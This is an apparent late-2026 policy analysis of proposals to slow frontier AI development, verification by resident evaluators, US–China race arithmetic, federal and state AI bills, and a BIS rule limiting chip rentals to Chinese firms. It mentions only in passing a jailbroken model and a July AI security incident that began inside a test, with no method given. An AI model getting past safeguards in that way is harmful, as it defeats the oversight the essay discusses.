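How much a 60 to 90 day wait would slow a developer depends on how often it trains a new model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days apart. If both had counted as big advances, a 90-day wait would have kept Fable 5 out of most of the work on Fable 5.1, though any time between the end of Fable 5's training and its release would have counted toward the wait. But smaller updates might not count as "much more capable", and a developer could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

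Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow, and will delay pretraining beyond January if its security is still not good enough. Diario TI adds that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. The count does not measure their severity, but it suggests the company had real work to do with the time. Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can drop them as it dropped the 2023 pledge.

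The table sets the proposals side by side.

| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers a limit | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | The government | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Independent tests |
| Employees' letter, July | Left open | A future need to slow down | Tools that researchers have yet to develop |
| OpenAI, June and September | Federal authorities | The planned release of a very powerful model | CAISI tests and outside audits |
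| Amodei, September | Developers jointly, then governments | Progress faster than safety work | Evaluators inside each company |
| Amodei, November | A qualified agency | Abilities that outrun safeguards, or a big advance over earlier models | Tests, audits and evaluators inside each company |

### Checking that a developer has slowed down

An outside tester can determine what a finished model does, but not whether the developer has been using it for research. Someone inside the company could see that, which is why Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. By late November, Anthropic had begun working with some evaluators of this kind.

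Evaluators may see less than Dario Amodei promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi, who supports most of the plan, writes that developers have let evaluators in without giving them an employee's full access, because developers have trade secrets to protect. If evaluators can't see the systems that train new models, they can't confirm that developers are observing a waiting period.

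Checking another country's compliance is harder still. Amodei's model for a speed limit agreed with China is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. The New Indian Express points out that a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a better comparison. Governments could detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere from a distance but not tests underground, so they banned atmospheric tests and left underground ones out of the treaty. An AI treaty might similarly begin by limiting something visible, such as the size of data centres.

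The threshold is also uncertain. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, although he preferred pacing to a pause. Officials would have to choose tests, and developers could train their models for those tests.

### Would slowing down help China?

David Sacks made the main objection when he said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts" (quoted in Rodriguez, *China's AI runs on American chips*).

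Amodei accepts that China must not get ahead, but argues that Washington can hold it back while American developers slow down. Export controls would give those developers the time a slowdown requires. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists better protection against model theft alongside the chip controls and action against distillation that he already wanted.

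The best attempt to test this with numbers is ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December. It starts from Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. It then cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Judging by how abilities have risen with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should put American models about 13 months ahead. The institute attributes most of the difference between the two figures to distillation, which it thinks shortens China's lag by about six and a half months.

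The same figures give a rough price for slowing down. Going from equal computing power to 16 times as much takes four doublings, so each doubling is worth

13 months ÷ 4 ≈ 3.3 months.

If American developers gave up half their computing power, they would lose a little over three months, or nearly half of their present lead over China. If they gave up three quarters, they would lose six and a half months and be roughly level with China. On these assumptions, they could accept a moderate limit and stay clearly ahead, but not a severe one. Anthropic's six-week delay would amount to about a fifth of a seven-month lead if it set the company back six full weeks, but the setback was probably shorter because smaller research projects continued.

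ChinaTalk concludes that holding back finished models, by contrast, would probably preserve the real American lead and might even widen it. Chinese developers learn from American models after release, by distilling them and by copying methods that have already worked. If American companies held each model back for six more months, Chinese developers would have to wait six more months to learn from it. ChinaTalk does not count such delays as pacing, however, since developers would go on improving their models in private.

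China's dependence on following American developers helps Amodei's case less than it first appears to. The more China depends on them, the more it slows when they do, but his own measures against distillation would reduce that dependence. If those measures worked fully, a Chinese developer would fall further behind, but an American slowdown would no longer hold it back. The United States would then begin a slowdown with a longer lead and lose it faster.

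All these estimates also assume that computing power will keep translating into ability as it has before. If AI starts to do most AI research, a month could bring far more progress than it does now. Amodei wants a speed limit for that situation, which is also when falling a few months behind would be the greatest disadvantage.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay from November 2025, estimates that concrete safety demands would set America back by perhaps 1 to 2 per cent in the race. That fairly answers objections to testing and transparency rules, but it doesn't apply to a cap on computing power or a 90-day wait, which would set America back much more. The essay adds that most people who want a full pause want one that binds China too.

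Chip controls cannot produce that agreement. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-sided race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In one version, the leader would like to pause, but the follower would use the time to catch up. The solution in that version is for the follower to become more afraid of losing control of AI, not to have fewer chips. A two-player model is a poor guide to Beijing's actual intentions, but the result points to a gap in Amodei's plan, which focuses much more on slowing China than on giving it a reason to be careful. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, reports that China's Global Times described Amodei's proposal as a way to curb China's AI and keep American dominance.

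The administration weakened Sacks' objection by licensing the $2.4 billion of Nvidia chips that went to China between July and October. If every month matters, those sales somewhat reduced the lead he was unwilling to give up for safety.

### The opponents, and the charge of self-interest

President Trump rejected the September proposal within days, calling fear of AI a "hoax" and saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China led, "nothing else would matter". In a milder response on 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry had no need to slow down together, and cited Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay shows that a company can act alone, but it doesn't address competitors that choose not to.

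According to ModelTalk, Sacks argued that product liability could address much of the risk and that an 18-month pause would hold back medical discoveries. Courts can make a careless developer pay for harm, but only after it happens, and no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. The concern about medical discoveries is a stronger argument against a pause than against a wait of two or three months, and doctors and researchers could keep using existing models during either.

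Trump also asked, as a reason for suspicion, when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Others were suspicious too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow the race. Anthropic went public in November. Karpf concludes that the industry should not police itself.

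The charge fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Tests, audits and resident evaluators cost about the same for a company of any size, so they burden the largest companies least. Amodei would apply them only to frontier developers, which spares small firms but still makes it harder for them to reach the frontier. The charge fits the waiting period less well, because that rule would apply only to models that are a big advance. It would delay whichever company was ahead and let the others catch up, which a company that only wanted to protect its lead would not ask for.

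Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complained that Amodei had written pages about keeping AI under control but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This is somewhat unfair to the June essay, which asked for safeguards against favouritism. But after the Pentagon's blacklisting and the June shutdown, Anthropic had more reason than most to explain how those safeguards would work.

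### What governments adopted

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). They agreed to internal controls and safety assessments by outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

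*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire their auditors. An auditor can find problems that a company has missed or played down. But the company chooses and presumably pays its auditor, as it does with its financial auditor, and the accord doesn't give the auditor or the government the power to stop a model.

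Four days before the signing, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the channel. Neither government agreed to slow down, but if the race model is right, this modest step may do more good than it appears to, because sharing accounts of incidents like July's could change how dangerous each government thinks the technology is.

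State laws are binding but mostly concern disclosure. Amodei lists three that Anthropic supported: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and SB 315 in Illinois. He says they are meant to provide transparency by requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Such laws help outsiders learn about dangers, but a company can comply by writing a document for that purpose. Thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California and kept its own policy alongside it.

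The European Union has the strongest formal power. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order its developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model in the EU. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Because the recall power covers only the European market, an American developer could give up its European customers and continue training at home.

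### Export controls as leverage

In October Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, described a less formal way to control developers. He was now also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, responsible for the government's relations with them. In an interview reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), The Information asked him whether export controls were an appropriate way to control developers. He said they were, citing past limits on encryption exports, and added that the government had other tools, including Justice Department enforcement.

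Michael cited the June shutdown as proof, saying Anthropic had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model. By Anthropic's account, the letter came more than four hours after officials first set a deadline, so his version fits only if the company's final refusal came more than two hours after the deadline was set. He also questioned the motives of companies that ask the government to stop them from doing something dangerous so that their rivals cannot do it first.

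Export controls are poorly suited to pacing development because they restrict foreign access, and American staff could keep training a new model in the United States while a licence requirement was in force. They are very effective for putting pressure on a company, which depends heavily on foreign customers and engineers. The 2018 statute allows controls only as far as security or foreign policy makes them necessary, and a court might not accept a company's lack of cooperation as enough reason. But the company would start losing customers the day the requirement took effect, long before a judge could rule.

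Michael's view also makes voluntary promises harder for outsiders to judge. A company that agrees to an audit or a delay may be acting out of caution or because of what happened in June.

### Bills for the next Congress

Some members of Congress want to replace this pressure with a law. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

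As written, the bill would not have covered the July attack that prompted it. The attack began inside a test, and the bill excludes events during structured testing. The attack also involved an unreleased OpenAI model, and the bill applies only to systems that a company offers to others.

Three broader bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would give the government power to block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues call two of them, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, the strongest yet. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model, much as Altman proposed in 2023. The third, the FRONTIER Act, is the least prescriptive. Its first version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but according to a November summary from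 one of its sponsors, the bill would let stricter state laws stand. Amodei also thinks federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would go furthest. Her framework, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would require an AI company worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress, renewable every ten years, and would bar it from owning both AI models and the infrastructure they run on. That would affect Google and Amazon at least as much as Anthropic. Jayapal has not yet introduced the framework as a bill, and it does not define an AI company.

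Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto with every member voting would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

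## The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese firms

While members of Congress drafted new laws on AI developers, the administration tightened the older controls on chips. In mid-November 2026 BIS released a 132-page rule, which took effect on 19 November. It mainly targeted Chinese developers' practice of renting advanced chips from other companies' data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia. They rented because Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries have needed a licence to buy such chips since 2023. BIS's decision in May 2025 not to enforce the Diffusion Rule let them continue.

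The new rule limits how much computing power overseas data centres can rent to Chinese companies without a licence. It also requires licences for chips sent to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

### The limit on rented computing power

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre provides "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It does not ban rentals. The threshold is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H100s. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on technology policy in Biden's National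 Security Council, told ChinaTalk that this was roughly 200 of the most advanced Blackwell chips.

At the rate assumed earlier for Biden's reporting threshold, 25,000 H100s would take 116 days to perform 10^26 operations, and 760 would take more than ten years. But DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which are about as fast as H100s, so 760 H100s could train it in a little under three times as long. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips without a licence to train a model that is good by the standards of late 2024. WilmerHale calls the licence threshold notably low and points out that the Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer receive more than twice as much without a licence.

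BIS counts data centres that share work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings. It counts unconnected sites separately, so a Chinese company could rent 760 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. It would work better for answering customers' questions, since each site can handle its own share.

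The limit also covers indirect customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a supplier may need a licence if a data centre's non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. Suppliers therefore have to ask about their customers' customers. If a data centre cannot or will not answer, Holland & Knight and WilmerHale expect BIS to presume that the supplier knew about the prohibited use. National Law Review takes a milder view, expecting the supplier to resolve the doubt before going ahead.

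### Existing contracts and the exemption

The rule covers chips that operators already own. If a Chinese developer rents 2,000 of the 5,000 H100s in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, the rented chips provide 31.6 million TPP, well over the limit. The operator would have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, reduce the rental to about 760 chips or end it. Applying by the deadline is not enough. BIS will review applications case by case, and Southeast Asian operators with Chinese clients expect licences to be hard to get, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint.

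The penalty for missing the deadline is not entirely clear. Under the rule's text, operators could face "future export restrictions", which would make it harder to buy the next generation of chips. The Journal also mentions fines, criminal charges and blacklisting. But WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which existing prohibition an operator would break by continuing an old contract.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to rank products and posts. The exemption applies only if the rented chips do nothing else and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. It excludes any system that generates new content. The exemption avoids disrupting a lot of ordinary business. However, Alibaba and ByteDance both run recommender systems and train advanced models, so either could move its recommendation work to rented chips in Malaysia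 and use the chips this freed at home for training. Even if BIS confirmed that the Malaysian chips only ranked videos, it could miss the benefit to the company's AI research.

### Licences for chips sent to five countries

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Such a requirement already applied to exports to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Holland & Knight adds that chips for the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless the deal involves only preapproved parties.

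McGuire said the four Asian countries were among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies, and that demand from China had moved there. Brazil was building large data centres for ByteDance and others, which he presumed was why officials included it. Large imports show where officials should look for smuggling, but they don't prove it, because a data centre that legally rents to Chinese customers also has to import chips.

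BIS will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls and how closely it works with American officials. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). BIS also warns in the rule that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

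### Chips that foreign factories make for Chinese designers

A Chinese company that cannot buy or rent Nvidia chips could design its own and pay a foreign factory, such as TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. A designer might also tell the factory that an AI chip was for something else.

In January 2025 the Biden administration addressed this in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS would presume that certain advanced chips were controlled AI chips unless the factory could show otherwise. A BIS notice (2026) lists three ways to do so, which involve approved designers, approved packaging companies, or designers authorised under set criteria. In some cases the factory or packager could vouch for the finished chip's characteristics.

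The November rule removes two of the existing ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is from China, one of the five newly controlled countries or one of a longer list of others. The designer itself now generally has to be approved or authorised. McGuire said a Chinese company therefore needs a licence for almost any chip made with a 14-nanometre process or better, even if it is not for AI. His example was a smartphone chip that Xiaomi makes at TSMC. Qualcomm, the American maker of phone chips, could gain sales from Xiaomi's difficulty, though McGuire did not think that was the rule's purpose.

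His justification was that China had illicitly made millions of chips at TSMC. A factory can measure a chip but cannot easily verify who will use it, so there is a good case for checking the designer. Checking designers also burdens companies with no connection to China. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot qualify as "authorised" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

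### Why the rule's authors thought the law allowed it

In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS said that renting out computing capacity was a service, not an export. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US export controls therefore did not stop data centres from renting chips to customers who would have needed a licence to buy them.

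The officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council who wrote the rule tried to avoid this problem by regulating the chip. An American chip in Malaysia remains subject to US export law, and under the 2018 statute, a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country is an in-country transfer. The officials reasoned that an operator makes such a transfer when it switches a cluster from a Thai bank's work to a Chinese developer's, even though the chips don't move. In the rule's text, they described the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls".

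The argument is reasonable for a customer that takes over a whole cluster for a year, but harder to accept for one that rents a few hours at a time, because the operator keeps the chips and its business of renting them out has not changed. WilmerHale thinks BIS appears to be claiming authority over the service itself, including when the provider is not American.

BIS weakened its own case by supporting the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit authority over access to controlled technology through cloud services. Officials could answer that they wanted to remove doubt, and agencies often ask Congress to clarify powers they think they already have. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS acted. If Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

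The rule's introduction makes a more doubtful claim about the past, that the 2023 control always covered cases in which a restricted company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions "significant but contestable". An operator that had relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have a strong defence, since neither opinion set a limit of one half.

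A foreign operator may still prefer not to challenge the rule in court, because it would have to keep asking BIS for permission to buy new chips while it sued. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, and BIS could change the threshold or the treatment of linked sites in response.

### Megaspeed

The claim about past rentals could matter most to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation over an unproven allegation of chip smuggling. Megaspeed has also faced questions about whether it gave Chinese companies remote access to chips in Southeast Asia. If BIS is right about the 2023 control, any such rentals could have been illegal even if every chip stayed where Nvidia delivered it. McGuire said officials could pursue the company on that basis.

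Business Standard reported that critics have asked why Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Listing the company would have cut off its supply of new American chips without waiting for a criminal case, but would not have recovered the chips it already had.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule within days of Jensen Huang's resignation over his links to a former Megaspeed executive. Some American media called the executive a suspected Chinese spy, a claim that AFP could not verify, according to The Straits Times. The argument for limiting rentals does not depend on whether that claim is true. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk suspects that the rule had been stuck at the Commerce Department until the scandal prompted its release, because a 132-page rule takes more than a few days to write. This is informed speculation, but it fits the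 unusual wording of the BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which credits two other parts of the government with writing the rule.

### How much computing power China rents

The Institute for Progress estimated in October that remote access supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power, according to the Journal. The institute put smuggled chips at another 22 per cent for 2026. The remaining 54 per cent includes Chinese-made chips and Nvidia chips that companies bought legally. ChinaTalk estimates the rented share at two-fifths.

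The two estimates could differ because they include different chips. If both count the same rented chips, ChinaTalk's 40 per cent share implies a total computing power two-fifths smaller than the institute's. Excluding smuggled chips would raise the institute's 24 per cent share only to 31 per cent (24 ÷ 78). ChinaTalk may instead count more chips as rented, such as those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies partly own or control.

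The figures may also differ because one describes all the computing power in use and the other describes only recent additions. The institute expects the rented share to rise from a quarter at the end of 2026 to a third at the end of 2027. If China's total doubled in that year, from 100 units to 200, rented chips would grow from 25 units to about 67, which is about 42 of the 100 new units. If the two-fifths figure describes additions, it is therefore compatible with the institute's forecast.

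None of these explanations is confirmed. Operators do not publish their customer lists and smugglers do not disclose their sales, so both estimates could be far off. In both, rentals are a large source, and in the institute's figures they are a slightly larger one than smuggling.

### What China would lose

A loss of computing power can be converted roughly into time. The figures in the last section implied that each doubling of computing power is worth about 3.3 months of progress, so each halving costs the same. For a 24 per cent loss, which leaves 76 per cent,

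3.3 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.76) ≈ 1.3 months.

The table applies this to each estimate. "Full enforcement" means every rental ends and nothing replaces it. "Half" means operators lose or drop half of the business.

| Estimate of the rented share | Setback under full enforcement | Setback under half enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, 2026 (24%) | 1.3 months | 0.6 months |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2027 (33%) | 1.9 months | 0.9 months |
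| ChinaTalk (40%) | 2.4 months | 1.1 months |

American models lead Chinese ones by six or seven months on most estimates, so full enforcement would widen the gap noticeably but not transform it. The Journal's report says the rule and the new enforcement officers put America "in the driver's seat", which is stronger than these numbers support. It quotes Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, as saying that even half-hearted enforcement would be "a pretty big shift". On this calculation, half enforcement would widen the gap by two to five weeks.

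The averages may understate the harm to China's best developers, because rented chips include Blackwells that Nvidia cannot sell in China. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Blackwells. If this unverified claim is right, losing rented chips would affect the largest training runs more than the chips' share of the total suggests. The harm could also be smaller than the averages suggest, because a company that loses a quarter of its chips will cut its least valuable work first, and small rentals and recommender systems can continue.

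Enforcement depends heavily on inspectors. BIS had eight export control officers abroad in 2025, including one for all of Southeast Asia. It should have 20 by the end of 2026, with new posts in Malaysia and Thailand, and up to 65 a year later if Congress provides the money. Inspectors can count the servers in a building, but to find out who is using them, they need account records, payment details and the names of owners from the operator they are inspecting.

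### How companies and host countries responded

Shortly before the rule, Nvidia told data centre operators that 51 per cent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. That limit would keep an operator below the one-half line that BIS now claims always existed, but could still leave it above the new threshold. The data centre in Johor, with 40 per cent of its chips rented to a Chinese developer, would have met Nvidia's standard and would still need a licence. The rule hurts Nvidia less than a sales ban would if other customers take the chips that Chinese firms give up. But Nvidia loses some protection against depending on a few very large American buyers, and ChinaTalk thinks worry about that dependence had pushed it towards Asian cloud companies.

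Those cloud companies have the most at stake. Investors have put more than $30 billion into data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours, much of it to serve Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Aolani, a Singapore company that had about $2.5 billion of hardware at the start of the year, now probably needs a licence to keep serving ByteDance, its main Chinese customer. It said it welcomed the new framework, and it aims for at least 70 per cent of its customers to be American companies by mid-2027. Some operators had expected a change and written contracts that let them cut off Chinese customers if American rules required it.

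The day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai operator, cancelled a $49 million land purchase and lost its deposit. A person familiar with the matter told the Journal that Damac provides infrastructure for Alibaba. The timing suggests a connection to the rule, but Damac has not explained its decision.

American developers stand to gain, because operators that lose Chinese tenants may have to cut prices for computing power. James Chai, a researcher in Singapore, said only American companies could match the lost demand. FriendliAI, a San Francisco company, had already signed with Aolani in September. The rule also meets a request from Anthropic, whose May policy paper listed chips rented abroad among the gaps that Washington should close.

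Bob Chen, the Shanghai investor, told AFP that the mood among Chinese developers was "worried" but not yet depressed. Zhang Yi, who founded the research firm iiMedia, expected acute short-term pressure on training and data centre construction. Jia Zijian of the education company Inspired AI said that companies building products on existing models were much less affected, because few of them train models and those that do can use ordinary chips.

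Malaysia has also moved towards closer supervision. The week before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Power use is a helpful check because an operator that claims to run 5,000 chips but draws only enough electricity for 500 has probably sent the rest elsewhere.

### Moving to Virginia

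McGuire supports the rule but thinks it has "one huge loophole" because it does not apply inside the United States. A Chinese developer that loses its chips in Johor could rent the same number in Northern Virginia, in which case China would lose no computing power.

McGuire believes Commerce already has the authority to stop Chinese firms from renting chips in American data centres. It would need a different argument from the one in the rule, because a chip in Virginia has never been exported and so cannot undergo an in-country transfer abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would be a firmer basis, since it covers remote access by foreign adversaries, not only exported chips. In the meantime, American providers still face some limits on serving these customers, because BIS's May 2025 warning about training models for Chinese companies applies wherever the data centre is.

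A move on that scale would also be difficult. American companies are short of data centre capacity at home, which is one reason they might want the chips in Malaysia, and Chinese customers would have to outbid them for it. Probably only some Chinese work will move. A Chinese developer in Virginia is also easier for Washington to deal with than one in Johor, because American courts can order the provider to hand over its records or cut off the customer.

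### More smuggling

Industry officials told the Journal that some small operators with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to disappear and smuggle their chips into China. According to the indictment in a recent American case, a company in Southeast Asia bought at least $510 million of servers, sent them to China, and hid their absence by showing a visiting inspector dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones. The case is continuing.

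If half of the rented chips in the institute's estimate were smuggled into China, the country would lose 12 per cent of its computing power instead of 24, and smuggled chips would make up 39 per cent of what remained (34 ÷ 88). Washington would be worse off in one respect, because an operator can cut off a rented chip in Malaysia in minutes, but nobody in the United States can switch off a smuggled one in Shanghai. The risk of smuggling is greatest between now and February, while operators are losing tenants and most of the new inspectors have yet to arrive.

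Smugglers could also set up in countries without a licence requirement, such as Nepal or Bhutan. McGuire wants the government to know about any purchase of AI chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars, wherever the buyer is. The Diffusion Rule would have given the government that information, but the November rule formally removed it from the regulations.

### Gains for Chinese chipmakers

Chinese companies were already moving towards domestic chips. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company was training its next Qwen models on its own chips. Chen called the American restrictions "a huge boost" to this effort, and Zhang thinks the move to domestic chips will become irreversible once Chinese hardware and software work well together.

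The rule gives Huawei more willing customers, but Huawei lacks factories, and the renting of chips in Malaysia did not cause that shortage. The limits on foreign manufacturing also make it harder for other Chinese designers to fill the gap with chips made at TSMC. Chinese developers will therefore probably have less computing power in 2027 than they would have had without the rule.

The longer-term gain is more plausible because it comes from developers' practice with Huawei's chips. When DeepSeek tried to train on them in 2025, it went back to Nvidia's after repeated failures. A developer that can't rent Blackwells has to work through such problems rather than return to Nvidia's chips, and its fixes make Huawei's easier for the next company to use. The gain will take years because many large Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia's software for training.
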